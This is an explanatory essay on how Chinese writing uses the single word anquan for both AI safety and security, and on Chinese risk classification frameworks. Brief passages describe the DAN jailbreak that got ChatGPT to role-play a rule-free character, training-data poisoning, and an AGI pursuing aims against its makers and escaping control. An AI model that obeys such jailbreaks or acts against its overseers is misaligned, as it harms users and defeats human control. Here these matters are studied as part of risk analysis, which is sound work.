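# Safety and security in Chinese writing on AI, and the risk management frameworks that follow

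## The word anquan and the difference between safety and security

Anquan (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security. An engineer can use it for a train's brakes and for the password on the train's control system. Context usually settles which sense is meant in everyday speech, but often doesn't in writing on artificial intelligence (AI). The usual Chinese name for the field, rengong zhineng anquan (人工智能安全), can mean "AI safety" or "AI security", which English-speaking engineers and governments often treat as different subjects. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to mark a turn towards national security and criminal misuse. Zhao (2026) opens *此安全非彼安全* ("this anquan is not that anquan") with this episode because Chinese computer scientists have long translated both English words as anquan.

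Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's school of cyber science and engineering, gives the example of a car's perception system. The system may endanger people by performing poorly even when no part is broken, and it may also be open to remote attack. If the minutes of a review meeting record both problems as "anquan risk", a risk manager cannot tell whether the engineers should study how the car might hurt people or how an attacker might break into it.

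Spiekermann observes that most languages, like Chinese, do not separate the two ideas. German uses Sicherheit for both, Spanish seguridad and Swedish säkerhet. Anquan is nonetheless an important term in the AI debate. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of how words cluster in American, European and Chinese texts on AI, lists anquan first in its table of central Chinese terms, with 196 occurrences. The table translates it only as "safety", although the study is about securitisation, the process by which politicians turn an issue into a matter of security.

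In China, computer scientists, safety engineers, scholars of international relations and law, and state bodies write about AI anquan. The state bodies include TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that writes AI risk reports for industry.

### Two standard definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish definitions of both "safety" and "security". *Safety aspects* (2014), their guide for people who draft standards, which engineers usually cite as Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Whether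 a risk is tolerable depends on the context and on the current values of society. A safe product therefore still carries some risk, and the guide recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because people commonly take "safety" to mean the absence of all risk.

The probability of harm depends on how often people meet the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask a chatbot about the dose of a medicine. The chatbot gets one answer in 1,000 dangerously wrong, and one in ten of the people who receive a wrong answer acts on it before a pharmacist or the label on the bottle corrects it. The expected number of people harmed is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on how severe the harm is, which could range from a rash to death, and on what society is prepared to accept.

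The usual reference for security is ISO/IEC 27000. The 2025 draft of that standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Information is confidential if nobody gets it without authorisation. It has integrity if it is accurate and complete, and it is available if an authorised user can reach it on demand. In an AI system, the information worth protecting includes the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers the system learns in training.

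As Zhao notes, this defines only information security, not security in general. Zhao cites the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, which ISO/IEC replaced in July 2026. According to its foreword, the new edition "is no longer a terminology document"; it defines only the terms it needs for its own explanations.

Neither definition depends on intent. Under Guide 51, an injury is harm whether a worn part or a saboteur causes it. The draft of 27000 lists human error, fire and flood as threats, alongside espionage and sabotage. The contrast many English speakers would draw, with safety for accidents and security for attacks, comes instead from two rules of thumb that engineering writers use alongside these definitions.

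### Direction and intent

As a rule of thumb, safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Zhao takes this test from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical systems, and presents it as a concise view, not a complete definition. The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, uses the same idea, defining safety as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside".

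*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the test to AI. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety failure, and so is a model that produces toxic text nobody wanted. Poisoned training data is a security failure, because the attacker damages the system itself. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction and argues that threat modelling is less suited than a safety framework to studying the harms a model does to others. Threat modelling is the security engineer's method of working out who might attack a system and how, and its purpose is to protect the system from its environment.

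The intent test separates safety from security by whether there is an adversary. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attack. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice adds a checksum, a short number she calculates from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether noise has changed anything. The checksum does not protect against Eve, who wants to alter the message on its way, because she can change the text and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key, which Eve does not have. The damage to the message could be the same in both cases, but only Eve can adapt to the defence.

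The chatbot calculation has the same problem. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to trigger a failure every time, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million uses. The rate of one wrong answer in 1,000 applies to ordinary users asking ordinary questions, so it no longer holds once someone has found a reliable way to make the chatbot give the wrong dose.

*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) combines direction and intent. It compares definitions of safety and security from power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and finds overlaps and inconsistencies. Its framework has two axes, which *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (Karanikas, 2018) summarises as system versus environment and malicious versus accidental. Together, the axes give four kinds of event, shown here with an AI example of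 each.

| | Nobody intends harm | Somebody intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system suffers | Accidental outage: a technician's mistake takes a model offline. By direction, security; by intent, safety. | Data poisoning: an attacker plants false examples in the training data. Security by both tests. |
| People or surroundings suffer | Accidental harm to a user: a chatbot gives wrong medical advice and the user follows it. Safety by both tests. | Deliberate misuse: a criminal gets a working model to write disinformation. By direction, safety; by intent, security. |

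The tests agree about the poisoned data and the bad medical advice. They disagree about the outage and the misuse.

Under ISO/IEC 27000, the outage would count as a security failure, because the system is unavailable and the standard lists human error as a threat. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, it would not, because nobody attacked the system. "Safety" is also an awkward label, because Guide 51 requires harm to people, property or the environment, and a chatbot outage lasting an afternoon may cause none. If a hospital relied on the model, however, the technician's mistake could injure a patient.

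Deliberate misuse divides specialists more openly. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, as Lin and colleagues note, counts it under safety, which there includes keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". Lin and colleagues put it under security, and Zhao's glossary likewise has misuse among the things that AI security must withstand. But Lin and colleagues' formal definition covers attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and a criminal who types a request and receives usable disinformation has attacked none of these. The model did what it does for everyone, and the victims are somewhere else. (Guide 51 has a milder notion, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for things like a child using a product in a way the supplier never intended. That is predictable behaviour, with no wish to hurt anybody.)

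The security label fits better when the criminal first has to get past the model's refusals (jailbreaking). Qi and colleagues suggest treating those refusals as a property of the system worth protecting in its own right. Bypassing them is then a security failure under the direction test as well, even if the model's answer is too simplistic to help a bomb-maker. Any harm that follows outside the system is a safety failure. One episode can therefore include both kinds of failure, but a risk register with a single anquan column would show only one entry.

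Karanikas has collected cases from outside AI that do not fit the two tests neatly. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984, so an attack can come from inside the system. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 counts as a safety event although the environment set it off. The co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 crashed the aircraft deliberately, yet the authorities investigated it as a safety event. Karanikas would keep intent as a criterion but apply it to the outcome a person wanted rather than to the action, since operators often do something on purpose that turns out to be a mistake. Even then, some AI cases remain unclear. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who feed a chatbot hostile prompts out of curiosity or for amusement, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

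English usage is inconsistent too, even though English has two words. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which deals with AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, uses safety to cover all unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and treats security as part of it. Qi and colleagues cite a writer from the security community who treats AI safety as part of AI security. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translation from Chinese therefore still has to find out whether it includes attacks.

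### How compounds narrow anquan

Chinese engineers and lawmakers do distinguish the two ideas in practice. They do it by putting another word in front of anquan, and standards and laws have fixed several of the resulting compounds. (GB/T is the prefix of China's recommended national standards.)

| Compound | English | Subject | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| gongneng anquan (功能安全) | functional safety | Danger from failures in electrical, electronic and programmable control systems | GB/T 20438; GB/T 34590 for road vehicles |
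| xinxi anquan (信息安全) | information security | Confidentiality, integrity and availability of information | GB/T 25069 |
| wangluo anquan (网络安全) | cybersecurity | Protection of networks and the systems connected to them | GB/T 22239; Cybersecurity Law |
| shuju anquan (数据安全) | data security | Protection of data | Data Security Law |

A finer division is yuqi gongneng anquan (预期功能安全), the safety of the intended functionality, which applies to a system in which nothing has failed but which performs too poorly for the road, like the perception system in Zhao's example. These compounds are clear within a single trade. A car engineer who reads gongneng anquan thinks of faulty electronics, not hackers. The security terms are less clearly separated. Three national standards for vehicles, GB/T 40855 to 40857, have xinxi anquan (information security) in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in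 their English ones.

The compounds do not provide a general word for either safety or security. The word added to anquan names a subject area, such as functions, networks or data, and nothing in it means "accidental" or "hostile". Readers know only by convention in each field that gongneng anquan refers to safety and wangluo anquan to security.

Zhao describes how hard it is for a Chinese writer to find a term for safety in general or security in general. For safety, gongneng anquan is too narrow because it means functional safety. Xitong anquan (系统安全) could be system safety or system security. Anquanxing (安全性), roughly "the property of being anquan", is also used for security, as in wangluo anquanxing. For security, a writer could combine information security and cybersecurity, but that leaves out physical security, supply chains and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access).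 The remaining choice is plain anquan, which also means safety.

Having one word for both safety and security is most noticeable when the two conflict. *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) describes a ship with a control that let the crew push the engines into a temporary high-efficiency state. Security engineers found that anyone could use it and proposed a password that would lock people out after repeated mistakes. Safety engineers objected that the crew might need the control in an emergency, when a frightened sailor could mistype the password and put lives at risk. The engineers settled on a lock for the door of the room instead. A Chinese author can tell this story clearly by naming the password and the danger to the crew. But the general lesson, that a security measure can reduce safety, becomes "an anquan measure can reduce anquan".

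Rengong zhineng anquan is formed like the other compounds. Its first part, "artificial intelligence", names a technology, and the term can cover the outage, the poisoned data, the bad medical advice and the disinformation. Zhao complains that Chinese researchers have to infer the difference between safety and security from context each time, because titles, keywords and the fields of a requirements document have no standard way to mark it. Zhao does not suggest that they are unaware of the difference. Zhao proposes a separate word for security, anbao (安保), which Chinese nuclear specialists already use in he anbao (核安保), nuclear security, alongside he anquan (核安全), nuclear safety.

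## How Chinese researchers sort AI risks into intrinsic and derivative

Chinese writers on AI more often keep the word anquan and specify where the problem arises. Neisheng anquan (内生安全), roughly "anquan that arises inside", refers to weaknesses in the AI system itself, such as in its data, algorithm or model. Yansheng anquan (衍生安全), roughly "anquan that follows from something", refers to harm that the system causes outside itself. The English terms are intrinsic security and derivative safety. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation*, use both terms to sort the problems of unmanned machines that work in groups. If a drone breaks a glass roof because its vision model mistook the roof for open ground, the weakness in the model is intrinsic and the damage to the roof is derivative.

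TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) similarly separates risks in the technology itself from risks in its application. Some authors prefer not to divide the subject. *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* (2026), for example, proposes new fields of study for AI and "security & safety" together. Authors who do divide it must still decide how to treat intent, because the terms "intrinsic" and "derivative" don't indicate whether anyone meant harm.

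### CAICT's categories in 2018

CAICT's 2018 white paper on AI security sorted risks mostly by subject. *Translation* (2019), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, gives excerpts in English. CAICT's researchers traced the risks to immature technology and malicious use. This distinction is close to the intent test, but their six categories do not separate the two sources.

Four of the categories concern cyberspace. Cybersecurity risks include vulnerabilities in networks and in the software used to train models, as well as malicious uses of AI that endanger whole networks. Data security risks are biased training data, tampering and leaks of private data. Algorithmic risks come from flawed designs and from decisions nobody can explain, and information security risks concern the content that AI helps to spread. CAICT then added societal risks and national security risks because it reasoned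 that problems in cyberspace would affect society, the economy and politics more directly as AI spread through them.

Bias, which is usually unintended, therefore falls in the same category as deliberate tampering. Physical injury is mentioned only briefly, at the end of the entry on societal risks, after unemployment and ethics, as something that AI "may even cause". No category covers an AI system that its operators cannot stop, although the white paper mentions Asimov's laws of robotics and the Asilomar principles of 2017 as signs of long-standing public concern. The word "controllable" appears several times, but mostly in connection with China's ability to develop its own chips, sensors and basic algorithms.

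The white paper also counted the use of AI for protection as part of AI security. Its examples were intrusion detection, financial risk control, censorship of online content and the monitoring of public opinion. Two years later, CAICT's *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI security framework"; Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020) sorted risks by whether they arose in infrastructure, in design and development, or in applications.

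### Fang Binxing's three parts

Fang Binxing, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, published *Rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全) in 2020. His English book, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*, published by Springer in 2025, uses both "security" and "safety" for the Chinese word *anquan*. It divides the subject into AI for security, AI security and AI safety.

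AI for security means using AI to protect something else, for example to detect an intruder on a company's network. It largely overlaps with the "security applications" in CAICT's white paper. AI security is separate and concerns whether the AI doing the protecting is itself sound.

Fang co-wrote the chapter on that part. In *AI Security*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the phrase as short for "AI intrinsic security", by which they mean vulnerability in five components of the AI system itself: data, framework, algorithm, model and operation. The data are the examples the system learns from. The framework is the software engineers use to build and train it, and it can have bugs like any other software. In September 2020, for example, the Chinese company 360 disclosed 24 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, a widely used framework. The algorithm is the method of learning, the model is the result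 of training, and operation is the running of the finished system.

Here, a problem counts as AI security if a component is vulnerable, even if nobody attacks it. An English-speaking engineer who follows Lin and colleagues' definition, which requires an intentional attacker, would therefore misread the chapter's title.

AI safety corresponds most closely to *yansheng anquan*. It concerns risks to people and things outside the AI system, such as pedestrians, patients or the power grid. Gu and Fang (2025) make this distinction between "security" and "safety" in the closing chapter, *The Future of AI Security*. They ask whether technical progress will solve AI security "problems" and, separately, how to prevent and control AI safety "threats".

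Fang also introduces the "artificial intelligence actant" (AIA), an actant being something that acts. Robots and self-driving cars are the obvious examples because they can injure people directly, whereas a chatbot usually needs a person to follow its advice. Fang proposes a "safety hoop" to restrain the actant, along with methods for assessing and testing it. The Chinese term for "safety hoop" is probably baoxian gu (保险箍). *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Fang co-wrote, lists among its funding sources a project on a baoxian gu for the state supervision of large models. The paper's English version of the project's name uses "guardrails" instead.

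A hoop of this kind could be useful whatever the cause of the danger. If it works like an emergency stop that halts a robot as soon as its bumper touches something, it would work after a programming error, a bad choice of training data or sabotage, unless the saboteur had also tampered with the stop.

### A delivery robot with poisoned training data

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot on a million photographs of pavements. Somebody with a grudge adds a few thousand pictures of people under umbrellas, labelled as empty pavement. The robot passes its tests because the company runs them in dry weather. On the first wet day, it drives into a woman with an umbrella and breaks her ankle.

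In Fang's scheme, the planted pictures fall under AI security, in the data component, and the broken ankle falls under AI safety. If the company had used a second model to search the photographs for suspicious labels, that model would have been AI for security. In CAICT's 2018 list, the tampering would fall under data security and the broken ankle under societal risk, which also includes unemployment.

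Under the direction test, the planted pictures are a security failure and the broken ankle is a safety failure, which matches Fang's classification. Under the intent test, the whole episode is a matter of security.

If a contractor had mislabelled the umbrella pictures by mistake, with no saboteur involved, and the same woman had broken her ankle, Fang's scheme would classify the case as before, because the weakness is still in the data and the injury is still outside the system. The direction test would also give the same result, but the intent test would now give "safety". Fang's division is therefore very nearly the direction test, except that it records the cause and the harm separately, and it does mix accidental defects with those an attacker could exploit.

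Putting accidental and deliberate defects under a single entry mostly helps whoever has to repair the robot, who must remove the bad labels and retrain the model regardless of who added them. The two kinds of defect are also often the same, since anyone who discovers that a model happens to fail on umbrellas can open one in front of it to make it fail. But a single entry makes it harder to prevent the next case, because a second person checking the labels will catch most of a tired colleague's mistakes, while a saboteur who knows about the check can choose pictures that pass it.

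The scheme also depends on somebody connecting its entries. A data engineer may know about the labels and a claims department about the ankle without either seeing that they are part of the same case. Jia and colleagues argue that the research literature has this gap too. Some research traces technical causes through data, algorithms and models, for engineers who make repairs. Other research studies harm to fairness, group rights and cultural values, for use in ethics and policy. They argue that too little connects the two for anyone to follow a risk from its technical root to its social consequence.

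### Sorting by what sets off the failure

Jia and colleagues propose sorting risks by what triggers them. They reserve neisheng anquan for risks that come from the model's technical features, inherent defects or unplanned behaviour, usually without any malicious outsider. They use yingyong anquan (应用安全), application security, for risks that an outside party triggers by deliberately attacking or exploiting the model. They compare the first to a person's constitution and the second to the immune system.

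This brings the intent test into the Chinese vocabulary without a new word for security, and it changes how poisoned training data is classified. Jia and colleagues list poisoning under application security, as an attack that pollutes training. Gu and colleagues sort by component, so they class a weakness in the data as intrinsic. The tired contractor's mistake would be intrinsic under either scheme. Fang co-wrote both works, which appeared in the same year.

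Jia and colleagues built their classification from cases in research papers, technical reports and the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, filled in a standard card for each case, and three human specialists reviewed the cards on which the models disagreed. In a trial on 100 cases, this procedure raised agreement between labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, from 0.74 with human labelling alone to 0.89. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

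The researchers kept 523 cards, covering January 2021 to December 2024, and grouped them into 28 types of risk. 255 cases arose without outside malice, and 268 had a deliberate trigger. The intrinsic types are mainly false statements, bias, answers beyond the model's competence and leaks of private information. The application types include poisoning, jailbreaks, misuse of the service and theft of the model. Because the collection draws on research papers, it will include attacks invented for publication, so the almost even split does not measure how often accidents and attacks happen.

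The line between the two groups is also less firm than the counts suggest. When Jia and colleagues explain their theory, application security includes mistaken use and changes in the environment, and the outside party may be a well-meaning user. When they define the categories for sorting cases, they require a clear intention to attack. If a nurse accidentally pastes the wrong patient's record into a chatbot, her mistake belongs to application security only under the first definition, and it is hard to call it a defect of the model.

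Having separated accidents from attacks, the paper scores them with one formula. It adapts DREAD, a method from computer security that rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, the number of affected users and discoverability. Jia and colleagues give each a mark from 1 to 9 and combine the marks as follows:

Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

Probability = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

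Jia and colleagues use an accident as their worked example. Researchers asked a search engine's chatbot ten questions about each of 50 common prescription drugs. Only 54% of the 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to serious injury or death. Jia and colleagues score the case 9 for damage, 7 for reproducibility, 8 for exploitability, 9 for affected users and 6 for discoverability. These scores give an impact of 9 and a probability of 7.2 (2.8 + 3.2 + 1.2), which puts the case in the "frequent" band and makes it a high risk.

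The discoverability mark moves the probability in the wrong direction in this example. A high mark should raise the probability of an attack, because attackers are more likely to find an obvious flaw. But a patient is less likely to take a wrong dose that is easy to spot. Jia and colleagues gave discoverability only 6 because ordinary patients can hardly tell a false answer from a true one. If the errors had been impossible to notice, the mark would have been 1 and the probability would have fallen to 6.2, in the band below "frequent", even though patients would have been in more danger. The overall rating would still have been "high" because the damage is so severe. The lower band would not change the rating for moderate or slight damage either, so with these marks the flaw affects the probability score but not the overall rating.

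### Misuse, jailbreaks and loss of control

A criminal can get a model to write disinformation even if none of its components is weak, so such misuse has no obvious place under AI security in Fang's scheme. The harm is outside the system and belongs under AI safety, as it does under the direction test. Jia and colleagues would count it as application security, which includes services set up in breach of a licence or terms of use to produce illegal or harmful content.

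Jailbreaks fit the component scheme better. The model's failure to keep refusing is an intrinsic weakness, and whatever a criminal does with the answer is derivative. Jia and colleagues illustrate their risk cards with the "DAN" ("do anything now") jailbreak, a prompt that got ChatGPT to play a character without rules. They file it under application security because a user triggers it deliberately, but most of the causes listed on the card are inside the system: the training data had too few examples of such attacks, safety checks had low priority while the model was generating its answer, and the model classified the role-play as harmless creative writing. An engineer trying to fix the problem would start with these causes.

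Loss of control is harder to classify, partly because the term is unsettled. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that the Chinese literature has no definition of shikong (失控), "loss of control", for AI. It distinguishes two sides of the word's ordinary meaning: a thing may fail to work according to set rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to steer and manage it.

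A machine that departs from its rules has an intrinsic problem. People can also lose control of a machine without this fault, for example by handing it so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. This loss of control is a matter of the relation between the operators and the system, so a list of components would not include it. Fang's hoop is relevant to both cases because it is meant to restrain the actant.

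Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the danger to the AI system itself. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI with broad abilities like those of people, and name three sources of risk: models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. They would assess such a system by its capability, motives and behaviour.

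Motive, one of the items on that list, is hard to classify by the intent test. If an AGI pursued its own aims against its makers' wishes, the result would count as an accident because no person meant harm. Yet the system might adapt to the defences against it, as Eve does in Lin and colleagues' example. Calling the risk intrinsic avoids this problem, since the label requires only that the cause be in the machine.

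Jia and colleagues' definition of intrinsic risk includes "unplanned behaviour", which could also cover loss of control, but none of their 28 types describes it. The type with the closest name, "exceeding capability", refers to a model that answers questions beyond its competence without indicating this. They leave catastrophic risks for specialists to assess case by case, arguing that language models still run in controlled settings and behave within a predictable range. They grade the remaining risks as high, medium or low.

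### Several meanings of neisheng anquan

The disagreement over poisoned data is one of several about the term neisheng anquan. Gui (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance and Development Trend Research*, uses it for a set of desirable qualities that developers should build into AI and regulators should encourage, rather than to sort risks. The English wording also varies. Gui's article uses "safety" in its English title and "endogenous security" in its English abstract.

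| Who | English name | Meaning | Where poisoned training data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Intrinsic security | Vulnerability in an AI system's data, framework, algorithm, model or operation | Intrinsic, under data |
| Jia and colleagues | Internal safety | Risk that arises from the model itself, usually without a malicious outsider | Not intrinsic; under application security |
| Gui | Endogenous security | Built-in qualities such as stability, explainability and transparency | No category; the term names qualities to strengthen |

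Outside AI the term is also the name of Wu Jiangxing's theory of how to design computer systems that can withstand attacks and failures.

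## Why some Chinese scholars treat safety and security as one field

Some Chinese scholars keep safety and security together on purpose. Engineers do so because the same flaw in a machine can cause an accident or let in an attacker. Safety scientists want to train people who can handle both. Scholars of politics and international relations work with a state doctrine that already puts many kinds of danger under the word anquan.

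### One architecture for failures and attacks

Wu Jiangxing, a communications engineer and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, calls his theory neisheng anquan. His *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security* (2022) translates the name as "endogenous safety and security" in its bilingual keywords, but translates neisheng anquan wenti (内生安全问题), the problem the theory is meant to solve, as "endogenous security problem".

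Wu Jiangxing (2022) argues in *Problems and solutions regarding generalized functional safety in cyberspace* that if parts fail at random, engineers can calculate how often the whole system will fail and design it to reach a reliability figure such as 99.999999%. That figure no longer holds once an attacker has found a way in. Security engineers usually respond by adding a patch, a monitoring program or something similar, which may have flaws of its own. Wu doubts that anyone can remove all the flaws, because large programs are too complex to check completely and no country makes every component itself. He also rejects "divide and rule", or designing for safety and security separately, because conflicts between the two would remain.

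He proposes an architecture called dynamic heterogeneous redundancy, in which several components do the same job but differ in design, and the system keeps changing which ones are in use. An input agent sends each request to a handful of components from a larger pool. A verdict module compares their outputs and passes on one that satisfies a voting rule, such as a majority. If no output does, the system changes the rule or cleans or replaces a suspect component, then tries again until enough outputs agree.

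The verdict module detects only that a component's output differs from the others, so the procedure is the same whether the component has worn out or a hacker has taken it over. This is Wu Jiangxing's main reason for treating failures and attacks together.

If three components each give a wrong answer independently once in 1,000 requests, two or more will be wrong on the same request about three times in a million (3 × 0.001²), and the vote goes wrong only if they also give the same wrong answer. But an attacker who finds a flaw that two of the components share may be able to make both give the same wrong answer every time. Wu Jiangxing concedes that errors will get through when most of the components in use are wrong in the same way. He expects this to be temporary, because a single dissenting component triggers replacements. If all of them agree on the wrong answer, no disagreement will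 trigger a replacement, although an operator can still order one from outside.

The idea of voting among different designs dates from the 1970s. Wu Jiangxing objects that the components of the older systems stay the same, so an attacker can keep trying until something works. Changing the components should make what the attacker has learned outdated.

To quantify this protection, Wu Jiangxing borrows from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which shows how redundancy can get a message through a noisy line. He treats an attack as another kind of noise. The comparison doesn't fit at first because an attack isn't random, which is also why Alice's checksum does not stop Eve. A computer also retains what an attacker has done to it, while Shannon's channel has no memory. Cleaning and replacing components is meant to erase that memory, so that engineers can treat attacks mathematically as random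 failures and apply ordinary reliability methods to both. How well this works depends on how much the components differ, and Wu Jiangxing acknowledges that large differences are expensive to design and maintain. He argues that frequent replacement reduces the need for them, and puts the extra cost at less than 20% of the price of comparable high-reliability products.

The architecture does not help against a stolen certificate or a cracked password, because every component will accept a valid login. It also has no theoretical advantage against a flaw in application software that all the components run, if the damage stays within that software. Wu Jiangxing would therefore use encryption and authentication against attacks through the "front door".

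Tests on cars have given good results. *智能网联汽车一体化安全问题与内生安全* ("integrated anquan problems of intelligent connected vehicles and endogenous anquan") reports that in white-box injection tests, where testers who know a system's internals plant faults in it, the architecture suppressed 100% of the faulty outputs that differed between components. The comparison is designed to catch such differences, though, and it is harder to determine how often the components fail in the same way.

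That question matters more for AI because neural networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar things, so an input that fools one often fools another. Researchers have tried to make the networks differ, for example by training each on a differently processed version of the same photographs. An attack that pushed one of these image classifiers below 1% accuracy left others above 90%. The results were less clear in a trial with person detectors, where someone held up a printed pattern designed to hide people from one model. The pattern also worked on a second model, and only a third still detected the person, so a simple majority vote would have missed them.

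If three chatbots had learned the same wrong dose from the same website, they would all give that dose, and the verdict module would have no disagreement to correct.

Wu Jiangxing nonetheless wants to extend neisheng anquan to AI. Ma (2026), in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* ("generative AI is evolving faster: how to guard against the new challenges"), reports on a talk Wu gave in Chengdu in January 2026. Wu said that most current AI problems are internal failures with no attacker, so attack-and-defence exercises are of little use in most applications. He wants the anquan of an AI system to come from the way it is built, not from later repairs. He also recommended credible test standards, modelled on the car industry's, to give regulators a basis for oversight and companies a clear target.

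### Three disciplines, each with accidents and attacks

Wu Chao, Wang Bing and Shi Zhiyong, of the school of resources and safety engineering at Central South University in Changsha, approach the subject from industrial safety. *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* uses "SS" for "security and safety" throughout. They are concerned about who will do the work. In January 2024, China's guide to graduate degrees included a field called "Intelligent SS" under safety science and engineering, but there was no similar undergraduate major. The paper proposes three disciplines.

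| Discipline | What it protects | Accidents it covers | Attacks and abuse it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent System SS | The AI system itself | Unreliable chips, design defects | Polluted training data, a hijacked interface |
| SS Intelligence Engineering | Workplaces, cities and other settings, with AI as the tool | Equipment failure, a worker without a helmet in a dangerous area | Crime, intrusion into a network |
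| Intelligent Domain Risk Governance | Society | Misdiagnosis by medical AI | Deepfakes, fraud with AI |

Wu Chao and his co-authors sort problems by whether AI is something to protect, a tool for protecting other things, or a source of risk to society. These categories are close to Fang's three parts. Each one includes both accidents and attacks, so the scheme does not split safety from security. A university that separated the two would have to divide each discipline in half.

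Their example is AI in a car. Specialists in Intelligent System SS would design the AI to run reliably and to resist attempts to deceive its sensors. Specialists in SS Intelligence Engineering would choose a suitable AI for the vehicle, make sure the AI and vehicle work together, and maintain the system. Specialists in Intelligent Domain Risk Governance would write the standards and the insurance terms for failures. The last two disciplines would draw mainly on people from occupational safety and security, while AI professionals would dominate Intelligent System SS.

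The best argument for joint training comes from their discussion of people and machines working together. In automated driving, they write, failures often happen because the human and the machine understand a danger differently, trust is misplaced, or responsibility is unclear. A driver who trusts the car too much is in danger whether a dirty sensor or a forged signal misleads the car. Training drivers to take over in time would help in both cases.

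The scheme is less successful at assigning each problem to a single discipline. Wu Chao and his co-authors list autonomous systems that evolve out of control under Intelligent System SS, and "AI out of control" under Intelligent Domain Risk Governance. The governance discipline is also very broad. It includes algorithmic discrimination, unemployment and "political risks related to social stability", and its suggested courses range from cognitive psychology to platform content review. Wu and his co-authors accept that such social risks are hard to quantify.

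### Anquan in state doctrine

Political stability has a much larger place in Chinese state doctrine. Xi Jinping introduced the comprehensive national security concept (zongti guojia anquan guan, 总体国家安全观) in April 2014. It originally covered eleven fields of anquan, including political, military, economic, cultural, ecological and nuclear. The National Security Law of 2015 treats political security as fundamental.

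In *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's approach and strategic practices in advancing global AI security governance"), Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025) describe promoting anquan through development as the core of this concept. They apply to AI the four adjectives China uses for security in its foreign policy.

- Common anquan belongs to every country, so no country should build its own by restricting another's development.
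- Comprehensive anquan includes a state's digital sovereignty as well as the data, algorithms and computing power on which AI depends.
- Cooperative anquan comes from dialogue, with the United Nations at the centre, and not primarily from military means.
- Sustainable anquan lasts because development removes the causes of insecurity, which for Liu and Xu includes sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries.

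Liu and Xu ask whose anquan is at stake, what it includes, how to achieve it and how to make it last. None of these questions depends on whether a harm is accidental or deliberate. They therefore regard American restrictions on chip exports as part of the anquan problem and advanced chipmaking in China as part of the answer. A domestic supply of chips could keep a hospital's chatbot running during an embargo, but it would not make the chatbot's advice on doses more accurate.

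Like other Chinese authors, they separate intrinsic from derivative risks. They count system accidents and security vulnerabilities as intrinsic. Their derivative risks are unemployment, the loss of human autonomy, and crimes such as data theft and fraud.

Chinese policy writing routinely pairs development with anquan. Liu and Xu quote Xi's formula that development is the foundation of anquan and anquan the condition for development. In its January 2026 report on AI anquan governance, CAICT similarly wants to put an "anquan core" into the "development flywheel". Liu and Xu argue on practical grounds that without technical progress, a country will struggle to solve the anquan problems that AI creates.

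Pairing development with anquan is less helpful when someone has to choose between them. A company deciding whether to release a model today or test it for three more months could cite both "development" and "anquan" in support of either decision. Liu and Xu also quote Xi's description of anquan as a "bottom-line requirement", which suggests a limit on development, but somebody still has to decide where that limit is.

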